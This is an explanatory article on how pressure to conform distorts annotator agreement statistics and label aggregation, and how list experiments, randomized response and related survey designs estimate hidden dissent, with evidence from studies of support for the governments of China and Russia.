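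In the divided population, pressure raises kappa from 0.04, which is near chance, to 0.81. A dataset maker who compared the two scores without knowing about the pressure would conclude that the pressured annotators had done better work, although they had recorded people's opinions less accurately.

When most people privately dissent, however, mild pressure can lower agreement before stronger pressure raises it. With no pressure, the population in the last row has a kappa of 0.16 because its members agree, weakly, on rejecting the official position. As some dissenters begin to hide their views, the opinions people express become more evenly split and kappa falls, reaching zero when about 29% of dissenters hide. Kappa then rises, passing its original level once more than 57% hide.

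Kappa also can't distinguish the three populations, because its formula contains q but neither p nor f. If nobody pretends to dissent, private endorsement can't exceed the public share, so a q of 0.95 is compatible with any level of private endorsement from 0 to 95%. High agreement on the official answer therefore sets no lower limit on private endorsement. But a dataset in which only half the annotators give the official answer is good evidence that the position lacks overwhelming private support.

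### What the model assumes

The calculation assumes that annotators work independently. If they discuss the items or see each other's labels, they may agree more often than q implies. The calculation also assumes that p and f are the same for every item and that nobody mislabels an item by accident. Real items differ, however, and people may be nearly unanimous about selling drugs but divided about one-party government. A single kappa would average over both kinds of item.

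Kappa also depends on the balance of official answers. If the official answer were "acceptable" for every item, annotators in all three populations would use that label 95% of the time. Chance agreement would be 0.905, the same as observed agreement, and kappa would be zero. Pressure can therefore produce a high kappa only if the official answer varies across items and annotators know which answer is expected for each. Most adults in a country with heavily publicized official values would probably know.

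Relaxing these assumptions changes the value of kappa but does not reveal hidden dissent. Completely honest annotators could have produced any set of labels, whatever its pattern of agreement, if their private opinions matched those labels. No statistic calculated from the labels alone can rule this out. To separate sincere from insincere agreement, a researcher needs further information, such as answers the same population gave under less pressure, or an assumption about how people behave.

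### Majority votes

Dataset makers often assign several annotators to each item and keep the majority label. This works well against random mistakes, because two people are unlikely to make the same one on the same item. But a majority vote doesn't correct for annotators hiding their dissent, because that shifts every label in the same direction.

With q at 0.95, the majority of three annotators gives the official answer with probability

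q³ + 3q²(1 − q) ≈ 0.993

or 99.3% of the time. With five annotators the figure is 99.9%. If the annotators in the majority-dissent population had all been honest, a vote of three would have returned the official answer for only about 22% of items.

The vote also removes most of the dissent that people were willing to express. About 5% of the individual labels reject the official position, compared with 0.7% of the majority labels. C-VARC's tie-breaking third annotator has the same effect when the choice is between two labels. In a dataset of personal opinions, such a vote would remove most of the disagreement expressed by a small minority.

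### Inferring the answers from agreement

More sophisticated methods estimate how reliable each annotator is and give more weight to the more reliable ones. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents one for patient records, where observers may record the same fact differently and nobody knows the true answer. Toloka's Crowd-Kit software includes this method for combining labels from paid online workers.

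The Dawid-Skene model gives each annotator a table of error rates, which records how often they choose each label when a particular label is the true one. The calculation can begin with a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote. It then estimates each annotator's error rates by comparing their labels with the probable true ones, and uses those error rates to update the probability that each label is true. These two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

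Cultural consensus theory applies a similar idea in anthropology, where a researcher may know neither the right answers to questions about a culture nor which informants know them. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, start from the observation that tennis players will give more similar answers to questions about tennis than people who have never played. They define an informant's competence, D, as the probability of knowing the answer to a question. An informant who doesn't know it guesses. If a question has L possible answers, informants i and j match with probability

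Dᵢ × Dⱼ + (1 − Dᵢ × Dⱼ) / L

The first term covers questions that both know, and the second covers matches in which at least one of them guesses. The formula can be reversed to estimate the product of the two competences from the observed share of matches, M:

Dᵢ × Dⱼ = (L × M − 1) / (L − 1)

One pair of informants yields only the product of their competences, but three or more informants form enough pairs to estimate each person's competence separately. The answers of competent informants then get more weight in estimating the key (the list of correct answers).

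The method performs well on factual questions. Romney and colleagues gave 41 students a general-knowledge test of 40 true-or-false items. They estimated each student's competence only from matches between students' answers, and these estimates correlated at 0.93 with competence calculated from the real answers. The method also recovered the right answer for 39 of the 40 items. It missed the statement that the star of *Spartacus* had the last name Burton, which is false but which most of the students believed.

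The formula gives the same estimates for all three populations in the table. With two possible labels and matches on 90.5% of items, the product of two annotators' competences is 2 × 0.905 − 1 = 0.81, so each annotator's estimated competence is 0.90. The product equals kappa, so it is the original agreement figure in another form. Romney and colleagues find that 12 informants with an average competence of 0.80 are enough to classify almost every true-or-false question with near-perfect confidence. Twelve annotators from the majority-dissent population could therefore appear to establish beyond doubt a set of values that 70% of that population rejects.

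The error comes from treating the inferred key as a record of private opinion. Both methods assume that, given the correct answer, annotators make mistakes independently. This is reasonable if "correct" means the official answer, because annotators know that answer and the few who depart from it do so separately. The methods then recover the official position accurately. If "correct" means what most people privately think, the assumption fails because annotators give the same false answer to the same items for the same reason.

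Suppose that the private majority agrees with the official position on 60 of 100 items and rejects it on the other 40, while annotators give the official answer 95% of the time on both sets. Each annotator then matches the private majority on 59% of items (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05). Two annotators with that accuracy and independent errors would agree with each other on about 52% of items, but these annotators agree on 90.5%. A model that assumes independent errors attributes the additional agreement to accuracy.

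Romney and colleagues check whether informants share a single key by using factor analysis, which summarizes the correlations among informants with a small number of underlying dimensions. The model fits if one dimension is far larger than the rest and every informant has a positive score on it. Among informants in a Guatemalan town, the largest dimension accounted for 69% of the variance in answers about which diseases are contagious, and the next for 8%. For answers about which diseases need hot or cold medicines, the figures were 23% and 20%, and Romney and colleagues concluded that the informants had no coherent shared beliefs about this. All three populations in the table would pass the check easily, because knowledge of the official answer is a single source of agreement.

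Weighting annotators by competence can also give honest ones less weight. In C-VARC's political scenarios, the five annotators chose the corpus's option at rates between 0.68 and 0.96. Wu and colleagues did not weight the annotators. If they had, and the inferred key had been the C-VARC option in every scenario, then with three options per scenario, the annotator who dissented most would have a competence of 0.52 and the one who dissented least 0.94. The method would treat the first annotator's departures from the official line as ignorance.

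Romney and colleagues intend their theory for "a shared belief system, not idiosyncratic preferences", and they say that preference data need other kinds of models. The theory therefore suits a dataset built by asking annotators what the norm is in a community, since that is a question about shared knowledge.

### Paying annotators for informative answers

Economists have designed payment schemes for questions whose answers nobody can check. In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, which pays people according to how well their answers predict someone else's, not simply for matching. The organizer starts with an estimate of how opinions are distributed and uses each annotator's label to update a forecast of another annotator's label. The first annotator earns more if the forecast is accurate.

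Suppose the scheme forecasts a 70% chance that the peer will say "acceptable" if the annotator does, and a 40% chance if the annotator says "unacceptable". It pays the annotator one dollar minus the squared error of the forecast. An annotator who privately considers the rule unacceptable, and expects the peer to be honest, also believes there is a 40% chance that the peer will say "acceptable". Labelling the rule "unacceptable" then earns 76 cents on average, while labelling it "acceptable" earns 67 cents, because the honest label produces the more accurate forecast.

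This depends on the peer being honest. If the same annotator expects peers to hide their dissent and say "acceptable" 95% of the time, an honest label earns 65 cents on average and the false one earns 89, so the scheme pays people to conform even before they consider any risk. Honest reporting is an equilibrium of peer prediction, meaning nobody gains by lying as long as everyone else tells the truth. In other equilibria, everyone gives an uninformative answer, and a well-known official position is an obvious answer to choose.

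The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in *Science* in 2004, does not require the organizer to know the distribution of opinions in advance. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. One part of the payment rewards accurate predictions. The other rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people collectively predicted. For each answer this second part is

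log(actual share / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. If 30% of annotators label a rule unacceptable but the average prediction was 20%, those who chose that label score log(0.30 / 0.20), or about 0.41. If the remaining 70% compare with a predicted 80%, those who chose "acceptable" score about −0.13.

The scheme relies on people reasonably treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who dislikes a rule tends to give a higher estimate of how many people dislike it than others do, and so expects the group to underestimate how common that opinion is. Giving one's real opinion is then the best way to earn the bonus, if others are honest and the group is large.

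Hidden dissent also undermines this. If 5% of annotators openly reject a rule and everyone predicted 5%, both labels score zero, so dissenters earn no bonus for honesty. If everyone had predicted 10%, open dissenters would score log(0.05 / 0.10), or about −0.69, and would lose money by being honest. A dissenter can expect to gain only if other dissenters speak out more often than the group predicts.

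Even if a scheme always paid more for honest answers, the payment might be too small. In Kuran's terms, the payment and the value an annotator places on speaking truthfully must together outweigh the harm to their reputation. If an annotator sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that a dissenting label will lose them a job worth $20,000 a year, their expected loss over one year is $20. A bonus of a few dollars won't persuade them unless they also place a high value on speaking truthfully. A bonus for dissent would give sincere supporters a reason to pretend to disagree.

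Payment also tends to create a record. The organizer normally has to link answers to accounts to calculate what each person has earned, and often needs a name or bank details to send the money. This may make the task more dangerous for someone who fears exposure. List experiments, by contrast, are designed so that the organizer usually cannot tell what any one person thinks about the sensitive item.

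## How do list experiments and randomized response uncover hidden opinions?

People who would hide an opinion from an interviewer may reveal it if nobody can trace the answer back to them. Survey researchers have therefore designed several kinds of question that make each respondent's answer ambiguous by itself. Because the researcher knows how the ambiguity arose, they can still calculate what share of the whole group holds the opinion. Comparing that share with the share who express the opinion when asked directly gives an estimate of how many people hide it, which no statistic on the labels can provide.

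### The list experiment

Judith Droitcour Miller introduced the list experiment in a 1984 dissertation. It is now by far the most popular design for sensitive questions among political scientists, according to *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020).

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many adults in a city agree that young people should pursue communist ideals. The researcher divides 2,000 adults at random into two groups of 1,000 and gives the control group four harmless statements:

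- The city needs more parks.
- Schools should ban mobile phones in class.
- Shops should close earlier in the evening.
- Football is more fun to watch than basketball.

In a list experiment, respondents in the control group report how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. The treatment group does the same with a list that also includes "Young people should pursue communist ideals".

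Suppose the control group agrees with 1.90 statements on average and the treatment group with 2.55. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the treatment group would also have agreed with about 1.90 of the harmless statements. The other 0.65 comes from the added statement, which raises a person's count by one only if they agree with it. The average increase therefore equals the share who agree, which is 65%. If 95% of similar people had agreed when asked directly, the researcher would estimate that 30% of the population conceals disagreement.

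The count protects the respondent because the same count fits many combinations of opinions. Someone who answers "three" to the longer list could have chosen any of ten sets of three statements, and four of those sets leave out the statement about communist ideals.

Political scientists first used list experiments in 1991, in a survey on racial prejudice in the United States. *Statistical Analysis of List Experiments* (Blair and Imai, 2012) uses this survey as its main example. Interviewers read out three things that might make people angry: a higher gasoline tax, million-dollar salaries for athletes, and pollution by large corporations. One randomly chosen group of respondents also heard a fourth, "a black family moving next door to you".

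### What the list experiment assumes

Blair and Imai identify two assumptions beyond random assignment, one of which is that adding the sensitive item does not change how many of the harmless items a respondent counts. Respondents don't have to be truthful about the harmless items, as long as their total for those items would be the same with either list. The assumption fails if people judge the items relative to one another, for example if a gasoline tax seems less upsetting beside an item about race.

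Researchers can partly test this. Adding an item to the list raises an honest respondent's count by zero or one, so the treatment group should not contain more low counts than the control group. If it clearly does, something has gone wrong. A faulty list can still pass the test, because small distortions are hard to distinguish from chance.

The other assumption is that people count the sensitive item honestly. This is most doubtful at the two ends of the scale, where the count reveals a respondent's answer to every item. In the invented example, a respondent who rejects all five statements would have to answer "zero", which reveals that they reject communist ideals. A cautious dissenter might say "one" instead, and this floor effect would make the estimate of support too high. If the added statement had criticized the official position, the risk would be a ceiling effect, because a critic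 who agreed with all five statements would have to reveal their view by answering "five".

To keep respondents from accepting all or none of the items on a list, researchers include one item that nearly everyone accepts and one that few do. They also pair items that people rarely accept together, so that most people accept one of the two.

Even a perfect list experiment can't remove the sensitivity bias that arises when people are unwilling to admit something to themselves. Blair and colleagues point out that it hides the answer from interviewers, bystanders and later readers of the data, but not from the respondent.

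### Careless answers

Some respondents misread the question or rush through it. Ahlquist (2017), in *List Experiment Design, Non-Strategic Respondent Error, and Item Count Technique Estimators*, shows that such mistakes can bias the result even when nobody is trying to hide anything, because the two groups have different numbers of answers to choose from. The effect depends on what careless people do. With four harmless items, the possibilities include these:

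| Careless respondents | Control average | Treatment average | Apparent support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick any possible number at random | 2.0 | 2.5 | 50% |
| Always give the highest number | 4.0 | 5.0 | 100% |
| Always answer "two" | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0% |

Ahlquist warns mainly of overestimates, which random answers are likely to produce when few people have the trait. When most people support an official position, random answers lower the estimate instead. If 90% of people sincerely agree and 10% of respondents pick a number at random, the estimate is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50%, or 86%. A researcher who got 90% from a direct question could mistake the four-point difference for hidden dissent.

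The length of the list may affect the count. *Artificial Inflation or Deflation?* investigated this possibility with national surveys in Uruguay and Honduras. When list length lowers the estimate, the effect is called artificial deflation. Researchers can measure it with a placebo list, which adds a harmless item instead of a sensitive one.

### The trade-off between bias and variance

The harmless items protect respondents by adding noise, and this makes the estimate much less precise. Suppose the counts in each group of 1,000 have a standard deviation of 0.9. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

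√(0.9² / 1,000 + 0.9² / 1,000) ≈ 0.040

or 4 percentage points. The estimate of 65% therefore has a 95% confidence interval from about 57% to 73%. If the researcher had put a direct question to all 2,000 people and 95% had agreed, the standard error would have been √(0.95 × 0.05 / 2,000), or about 0.5 points.

A direct question can thus give a precise answer that is wrong, while a list can give an answer that is right on average but far off in any one survey. Statisticians compare the two by the root mean square error, which combines both problems:

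RMSE = √(bias² + standard error²)

If 95% of people say they agree but only 80% really do, the direct question has an error of about 15 points, while the list experiment has an error of 4 points if its assumptions hold. If 93% really agree, the direct question has an error of only about 2 points, so the list experiment is the worse choice even though it removes the bias.

Blair and colleagues used typical values from past studies to calculate when a list experiment is more accurate than a direct question. For an opinion that half the population holds, a list experiment with 2,000 people had a standard error of 4.09 points, compared with 1.10 for a direct question. Its variance was about 14 times as large, so it would need 28,000 people to match the direct question's precision. The list experiment is more accurate only if the direct question's bias exceeds about 4 points with 2,000 respondents,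 or 5.5 points with 1,000.

Proving that people hide their views is harder than estimating how many hold them. Blair and colleagues found that a study with 1,000 respondents has an 80% chance of detecting the bias from hidden views only if that bias exceeds 16 percentage points. The estimates are noisy. For example, the counts that Blair and colleagues reprint from a survey held after Kenya's 2007 election give an estimate of about 20% of Kenyans receiving money from a party or politician, and 24% voting for someone because of such money. The true share can't be higher for votes than for payments, but each estimate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

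A double list reduces the problem. Every respondent answers two lists of different harmless items, with the sensitive item added to list A for half of them and to list B for the other half. The researcher then averages the two estimates. Since everyone supplies information about the sensitive item, the variance falls by about half. However, both lists must satisfy the assumptions, and a respondent alarmed by an item on the first list may answer the second more guardedly. Choosing the harmless items well reduces the variance by a further 40 to 55%, according to Blair and colleagues.

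### Warner's randomized response

Stanley Warner published the first randomized response design in 1965. The respondent uses a chance device, such as a spinner, and keeps the result secret. With probability c, the device selects a statement, such as "I agree that young people should pursue communist ideals". Otherwise, it selects the opposite, "I do not agree that young people should pursue communist ideals". The respondent truthfully answers "yes" or "no" to the selected statement, and the researcher doesn't know which one it was.

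Let π be the share of people who agree. A "yes" comes either from someone who agrees and got the statement, or from someone who disagrees and got its negation. The expected share of "yes" answers, λ, is therefore

λ = cπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)

Solving for π gives the estimator:

π = (λ − (1 − c)) / (2c − 1)

If c is 0.75 and 60% of people agree, 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 55% will say "yes". The researcher sees only the 55% and calculates (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.50 = 0.60.

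The observed share of "yes" answers has the usual variance of a proportion, λ(1 − λ)/n. The estimator divides that share by 2c − 1, so its variance is

λ(1 − λ) / (n(2c − 1)²)

With 2,000 people in the example, the standard error is 2.2 points, twice that of a direct question but about half that of a typical list experiment.

The protection is only partial. In the example, 40% of people disagree, but 67% of those who say "no" do. An official who could link answers to names would have some reason to suspect anyone who said "no". Setting c at 0.6 would lower the 67% to 50% but raise the standard error to 5.6 points. At c = 0.5, the answers reveal nothing about individual respondents or the group.

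The forced-response design, a common variant, uses the randomizing device to instruct some respondents to say "yes" whatever they think. It is easier to explain, but a "no" then proves that the respondent did not agree, which is a problem where disagreement is dangerous. A researcher studying an official position would need to force some "no" answers as well, so that sincere supporters sometimes give them.

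### The crosswise model

The crosswise model replaces the spinner with a second question. A respondent might consider whether they agree with the statement about communist ideals and whether their mother's birthday is in January or February. They report only whether the two answers are the same or different. Since about one-sixth of birthdays fall in those months, the researcher can calculate the share of respondents who agree with the statement.

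In *More is not always better*, Höglinger and Jann derive the estimators for several randomized response designs from one general formula. In that formula, the crosswise model is equivalent to Warner's design, with c equal to the probability of a "yes" to the harmless question. If c is 1/6 and 60% agree with the sensitive statement, the expected share of "same" answers is 1/6 × 0.60 + 5/6 × 0.40, or about 43%.

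Its supporters argue that the instructions are easy to follow and that neither answer looks safer than the other. But the protection depends on the second answer staying secret. A government that holds birth records and can identify the respondent could work out their opinion exactly. A question about something no authority has on file would be safer.

People who answer at random bias the estimate, as they do in a list experiment. Half of them say "same", which the formula converts into 50% agreement. If 95% of people sincerely agree but 20% of respondents answer at random, the estimate falls to 86%, and the nine-point drop can be mistaken for hidden dissent.

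### Endorsement experiments and implicit tests

An endorsement experiment measures a sensitive opinion indirectly. Respondents typically rate a policy, and a random half are told that a certain group or politician supports it. If the endorsement lowers the average rating, the researcher infers that people dislike the endorser. No single rating reveals what that respondent thinks of the endorser, but the size of the effect doesn't directly show what share of the population holds the opinion, so the researcher needs a statistical model and preferably several questions. The method may also fail when the endorser is a ruling party, because rating one of its policies low could itself feel dangerous.

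Implicit association tests measure how quickly people sort words or pictures on a computer. If someone sorts faster when "Party" shares a key with pleasant words than with unpleasant words, this counts as a positive association. The tests are meant to measure reactions that people can't easily control or may not be aware of.

This protects people differently from a list or a spinner, because the computer records a score for each person. Someone who fears surveillance has no reason to find the test reassuring, and may worry more about a result they can't control. They could also distort the score by slowing down on purpose. Even an undistorted score measures the strength of an association rather than endorsement. A person may associate the Party with pleasant words after years of hearing them together and still reject its policies.

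### A referendum with a known result

Indirect methods often produce different figures from direct questions, but the difference alone doesn't show which is right. In *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro could check because they asked about a vote with an official count. In November 2011, Mississippi voted on an amendment declaring that life begins at conception. A poll taken a day earlier found only 44% of likely voters opposed, but 57.6% voted "no" and the amendment failed.

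Rosenfeld and colleagues conducted a telephone survey of 2,655 people whose participation in the election was confirmed by public records. They lived in 19 counties that had rejected the amendment by more than the counties' support for the Republican candidate for governor would predict. In those counties 65.3% had voted "no", but only about 30% of respondents said so when the interviewer asked directly. Excluding everyone who reported no vote either way raised the figure only to 40%.

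The table compares the methods. A negative error means that the method underestimated the "no" vote on average across the counties, after weighting for differences between respondents and voters.

| Method | Respondents | Average error | Gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 2,655 | −23.6 points | 19% |
| List experiment | 1,352 | −14.9 points | about 2% |
| Endorsement experiment | 1,841 | +6.9 points | under 1% |
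| Randomized response | 943 | +4.0 points | 13% |

For randomized response, interviewers asked people to toss a coin and say "yes" if it landed on heads or if they had voted for the amendment. Of those who answered, 68.5% said "yes". Half would have done so because of the coin, so the estimated share who voted for the amendment is (0.685 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 37%. This puts the estimated share who voted against it at 63%, very close to the official result.

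The method worked well, but not perfectly. In a practice round about whether they had voted at all, 8% of respondents said "no", although everyone in the sample had voted and the correct answer was "yes" whatever the coin showed. When interviewers later asked about the practice toss, 65% of those who replied reported heads. Some people may not have tossed a coin, and if they said "heads" anyway, the corrected estimate of the "no" vote is 55%, still far more accurate than the estimate from the direct question. The design also protected "no" voters less than it seemed to, because nobody who had voted for the amendment could truthfully answer "no".

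The list experiment did worse, estimating the "no" vote at 43.8%, with a confidence interval (31% to 57%) that excludes the true figure. It also failed the test for whether respondents changed their answers to the harmless items, and Rosenfeld and colleagues could not explain why. In the endorsement experiment, half the respondents were told that Governor Phil Bryant had campaigned for the amendment, which lowered his favourable ratings from about 67% to 63%. The model that converted this drop into an estimated vote share was fairly accurate, but its standard error was about twice that of randomized response.

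### Dice games and false positives

If some people with a trait deny it and an equal number without it appear to admit it, the errors cancel out and the estimated share is still correct. The Mississippi study couldn't detect such errors because nobody knew how any one person had voted.

Höglinger and Jann recruited 6,505 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and offered a $2 bonus for winning a dice game. In one version, players won if they rolled a six. The computer recorded the roll, so the researchers knew who had lied to get the money. In the other, players silently predicted the roll and then reported whether they had been right. The researchers couldn't identify individual cheats in this version, but they could estimate how many there were, because only about one prediction in six should be correct.

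Players then answered a question about whether they had been honest. Some answered directly, and others through the crosswise model or one of two other forms of randomized response.

About 25% of players in the prediction game cheated. Only 10% of the cheaters admitted it when asked directly, compared with 28% under the crosswise model. But the crosswise model also classified 10.7% of the honest players as cheaters. Its overall estimate of about 15% was closer to the true rate than any other method's. By these figures, more than half of that estimate came from false positives, with honest players contributing about 8 percentage points (0.75 × 10.7%) and real cheaters 7 (0.25 × 28%).

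The flaw was clearer in the roll-a-six game, where about 5% of players cheated. The direct question gave an accurate figure because roughly 70% of the cheaters confessed and few honest players did. The crosswise model had a false positive rate of 11.9% and overestimated cheating by about 8 percentage points. The two other designs produced few false positives, but they did not get significantly more cheaters to confess in either game. No method classified players more accurately overall than the direct question.

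Höglinger and Jann suspect that confusion caused the false positives. They also suggest that secrecy can protect people who lie as well as people who confess. Cheaters in the roll-a-six game knew that the computer might expose a false denial, and randomized response may have given some of them a safe way to deny cheating.

These results come from paid online workers answering a question about a small bonus, so they are weak evidence of how people behave when an honest answer could lose them their job. In *More than random responding* (2022), Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch defend the crosswise model against the criticism that random answers explain its higher estimates. Still, the error that Höglinger and Jann found would matter a great deal in research on official positions, because it makes a population with little dissent appear to have more.

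### Evidence without a known answer

Most studies have no official count or recorded dice roll to check answers against, so they compare an indirect estimate with a direct one and treat the less flattering figure as more accurate. Schnell and Thomas, in *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model*, combined results for 141 items from 33 publications and found that crosswise estimates were on average 4.88 points higher than direct ones. For list experiments, *A Meta-analysis of the Relative Effectiveness of the Item Count Technique* combined 246 results from 54 studies and found an average difference of 8.9 points.

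Such averages could come from more honest answers, but also from careless ones. If 10% of people have a trait and 20% of respondents answer a crosswise question at random, the estimate will be 8 points too high even if everyone else answers truthfully. More comparisons make the average more precise but can't separate the two causes.

The results also vary by subject. Blair and colleagues collected list experiments up to the end of 2017 and found almost no sensitivity bias in questions about racial, religious or sexual prejudice. For racial prejudice, direct questions produced estimates about 4 points higher than lists, although the difference was not statistically significant. Respondents may have answered the direct questions candidly, or the lists may not have reassured them.

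A survey in Spain suggests another way that lists can fail. In *A Scent of Strategy*, Rinken, Pasadas-del-Amo and Trujillo-Carmona (2024) asked 1,965 people how many groups on a list they felt antipathy towards. The control list contained labour unionists, multi-millionaires, compulsive gamblers and drug dealers, and the treatment list added immigrants. Among left-wing respondents, the longer list had a lower average, which implied that minus 11% of them disliked immigrants.

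Chance could explain this, since the result was significant only at the 90% level. But Rinken and colleagues suspect that some left-wing respondents lowered their count by more than one to show that they did not dislike immigrants. Sincere people can't state their position openly through a count, so they may exaggerate it. The same motive could lead keen supporters of an official position to report too many items, which would inflate the estimate of support and hide other people's dissent.

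Larger samples don't solve the problem. *Is it Time to Put a Moratorium on List Experiments* (2025) describes a double list experiment on domestic violence with more than 24,000 respondents in Norway. On both lists, adding the sensitive item significantly lowered the number of experiences people reported. An extra item can't lower an honest count, and chance is an unlikely explanation with so many respondents.

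### A share of a group, not one person's opinion

List experiments, randomized response, the crosswise model and endorsement experiments estimate what share of a group holds an opinion, but they don't reveal which members hold it unless a badly designed list or a forced answer accidentally exposes someone. If a direct question gives 95% support and a list experiment gives 65%, a researcher may conclude that about 30% of the group conceals disagreement, but can't identify those people or correct their individual answers.

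Some statistical models for list experiments estimate the probability that each respondent holds the hidden opinion, based on characteristics such as age and education. They predict this from the answers of similar people, so two respondents with the same characteristics and the same count get the same probability even if one is sincere and the other isn't. Ahlquist adds that a widely used model of this kind treats the lowest and highest counts in the treatment group as truthful. Well-designed lists produce few such counts, so a handful of careless answers can distort the results.

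Researchers can compare groups, such as older and younger people, but they need large samples. Blair and colleagues calculate that with 2,000 respondents, support in two groups must differ by more than 20 percentage points before a list experiment has an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

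## How much support for official positions disappears when answers are hidden?

In two online surveys in 2020, about 95% of Chinese respondents said they supported Xi Jinping's leadership when asked directly. The estimate fell to 65% to 70% when the same people could hide their answer by reporting only how many statements on a list they agreed with, a method called a list experiment. *What We Know About Public Opinion in China* (Truex, 2025) cites these surveys, by Carter, Carter and Schick, as evidence that expressed support for the Communist Party is exaggerated. Other list experiments in China have found gaps of 4 to 28 percentage points. In Russia, researchers found gaps of around 20 points for Vladimir Putin, but their lists also lowered the estimated popularity of Fidel Castro, whom Russians have little reason to lie about.

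### Support for Xi Jinping and the political system

A market research firm recruited about 2,000 people in June 2020 and another 2,000 in November, using quotas to match the 2010 census on age, gender, income and province. Respondents first said how far they agreed with several statements about China's government. The same statements later appeared in lists. In one list, the control group counted how many of three harmless statements they agreed with: "I eat out everyday", "Being frugal is a virtue" and "I love being close to nature". The treatment group's list added "I support Comrade Xi Jinping's leadership".

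| Statement | Agreed when asked directly | List estimate |
|---|---|---|
| I support Xi Jinping's leadership | about 95% | 65–70% |
| The government works for the people and responds to their needs | 90–94% | about 65% |
| China's system of government is better than any other I can think of | 85–89% | just over 50% |

The article gives the average gap as 28.5 percentage points in its introduction and 25.5 in its conclusion. The rounded figures in the table imply an average of about 30, which is closer to 28.5.

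The surveys also covered protest. In June, 64% of respondents said directly that they would not protest against the government, and 8% of those (about 5% of the whole sample) gave fear as the reason. In the list version, nearly 40% agreed that they would not protest because they were afraid. The two figures are not fully comparable because the direct question made people choose between fear and support for government policy, while people who felt both could count the statement in the list.

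About half of the respondents also failed a counting check, in which the researchers asked about three harmless preferences, such as hiking and travel, first directly and then in a list. If half of all respondents had picked numbers at random, the estimated support for Xi would have fallen from 95% to about 73% (0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 50%) without anyone hiding an opinion. Random answers at the same rate would have reduced support for the system of government only to about 69%, well above the estimate of just over 50%. Excluding the people who failed the check barely changed the results, which suggests that random answers were not the main cause of the drop.

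### Other list experiments in China

In *Making the List*, Nicholson and Huang (2022) surveyed 1,602 adults online between April and June 2018. Respondents in the control group reported how many of four groups they trusted: neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police. One treatment group's list added the central government, and another's added the county or municipal government. A separate list covered China's removal of presidential term limits that March.

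The political scientist Wenfang Tang put a list about trust in the central government into the World Values Survey of 2012–13, which interviewed a nationally representative sample face to face. Li, Lü and colleagues (2026) used a national face-to-face survey from 2015 in *The shadow of social desirability bias*, which is mainly about how insincere answers distort regressions. They asked 12,156 people how many of several professions they trusted. The list contained doctors, scientists, teachers and lawyers, with county or district officials as the added item.

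| Study | Subject | Direct | List | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang, 2012–13 | Trust in central government | 92% | 88% | 4 |
| Li and colleagues, 2014–15 | Trust in county officials | 37.8% | 23.4% | 14.4 |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Trust in central government | 90.4% | 76.7% | 13.7 |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Trust in local government | 72.3% | 67% | 5.3 |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Removing the term limit | 59.6% | 37% | 22.6 |

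Tang's small gap suggests that people were candid both times, but they could also have been equally guarded. Carter, Carter and Schick object that some of Tang's harmless items were easy to verify, such as whether someone attends a sports match every week. They add that floor and ceiling effects weakened the protection, and that people in face-to-face surveys sometimes count the items on their fingers in front of the interviewer. Nicholson and Huang suggest that their result differs from Tang's because the question became more sensitive between 2012–13 and 2018.

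Nicholson and Huang's estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for trust in local government includes 50%, so the margin of error around the 67% estimate is at least 17 points, and chance could easily account for a 5.3-point gap. The interval for support for removing the term limit also includes 50%, so the list provides no evidence that a majority supported the removal, but it does not prove that a majority opposed it. The 59.6% support under direct questioning counts only people who took a side. Among those who had chosen "neither support nor oppose", estimated support from the list was 44.2%, and Nicholson and Huang suspect that many of them were tacit opponents.

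The term limit result shows why a general question about trust is a poor guide to opinions on particular policies. The survey found that a majority trusted the central government, but it did not find majority support for a major decision made shortly before.

The county officials' figure has a different weakness, because the direct answers come from another survey. In that survey, 14,368 people rated their trust in local officials from 0 to 10 in 2014, and Li and colleagues counted a score of 6 or more as trust. Part of the 14-point gap may therefore come from the different question, sample or year. Still, fewer than four in ten people expressed trust in these officials even when an interviewer asked them directly, so the Chinese public does not report high trust in every level of government.

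### Online samples and larger gaps

Robinson and Tannenberg's 2018 working paper, *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, tested four common measures of support for the Chinese government in an online survey and found gaps of 16 to 22 points between direct and hidden answers. According to Truex, the version published in 2019 puts self-censorship higher, at about 24.5 to 26.5% of respondents. Nicholson and Huang report that in another online study, by Li, Shi and Zhu in 2018, distrust of national leaders was 28 points higher in a list experiment than when people were asked directly.

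Carter, Carter and Schick point out that Robinson and Tannenberg's respondents were younger, richer, more educated and more urban than the population. Robinson and Tannenberg found the most self-censorship among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents, so a sample with too many people from these groups would exaggerate how much the population conceals. Nicholson and Huang weighted their results to match Chinese adults who use the internet, and suggest that the unweighted results of the two earlier studies may overstate the problem.

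Online panels have problems that quotas and weights do not solve. Truex warns that some members are in effect professional survey takers who may rush, and that bots are a growing problem. Truex has also never seen a survey that adequately represented Tibetans or Uyghurs, and weighting cannot recover the opinions of people who are missing from the data.

### Does fear explain the overstatement?

Experts disagree on whether the gaps are large enough to discredit ordinary surveys. *Political Trust in China* (Li, 2025) lists three studies that found a significant amount of preference falsification and four that found the bias too small to invalidate survey results. One of those four, *Who is afraid of the Chinese state?* (Stockmann, Esarey and Zhang, 2018), tested attitudes to the state without asking people to judge it.

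Stockmann and colleagues exposed adults in China to the name of a central political institution, then had them evaluate television advertisements. Participants' positive feelings towards the state carried over to the advertisements, an effect called affect transfer. If participants had only been pretending to like the state, the name should not have made the advertisements more appealing. Stockmann and colleagues conclude that the result casts doubt on fear as an explanation for high reported trust.

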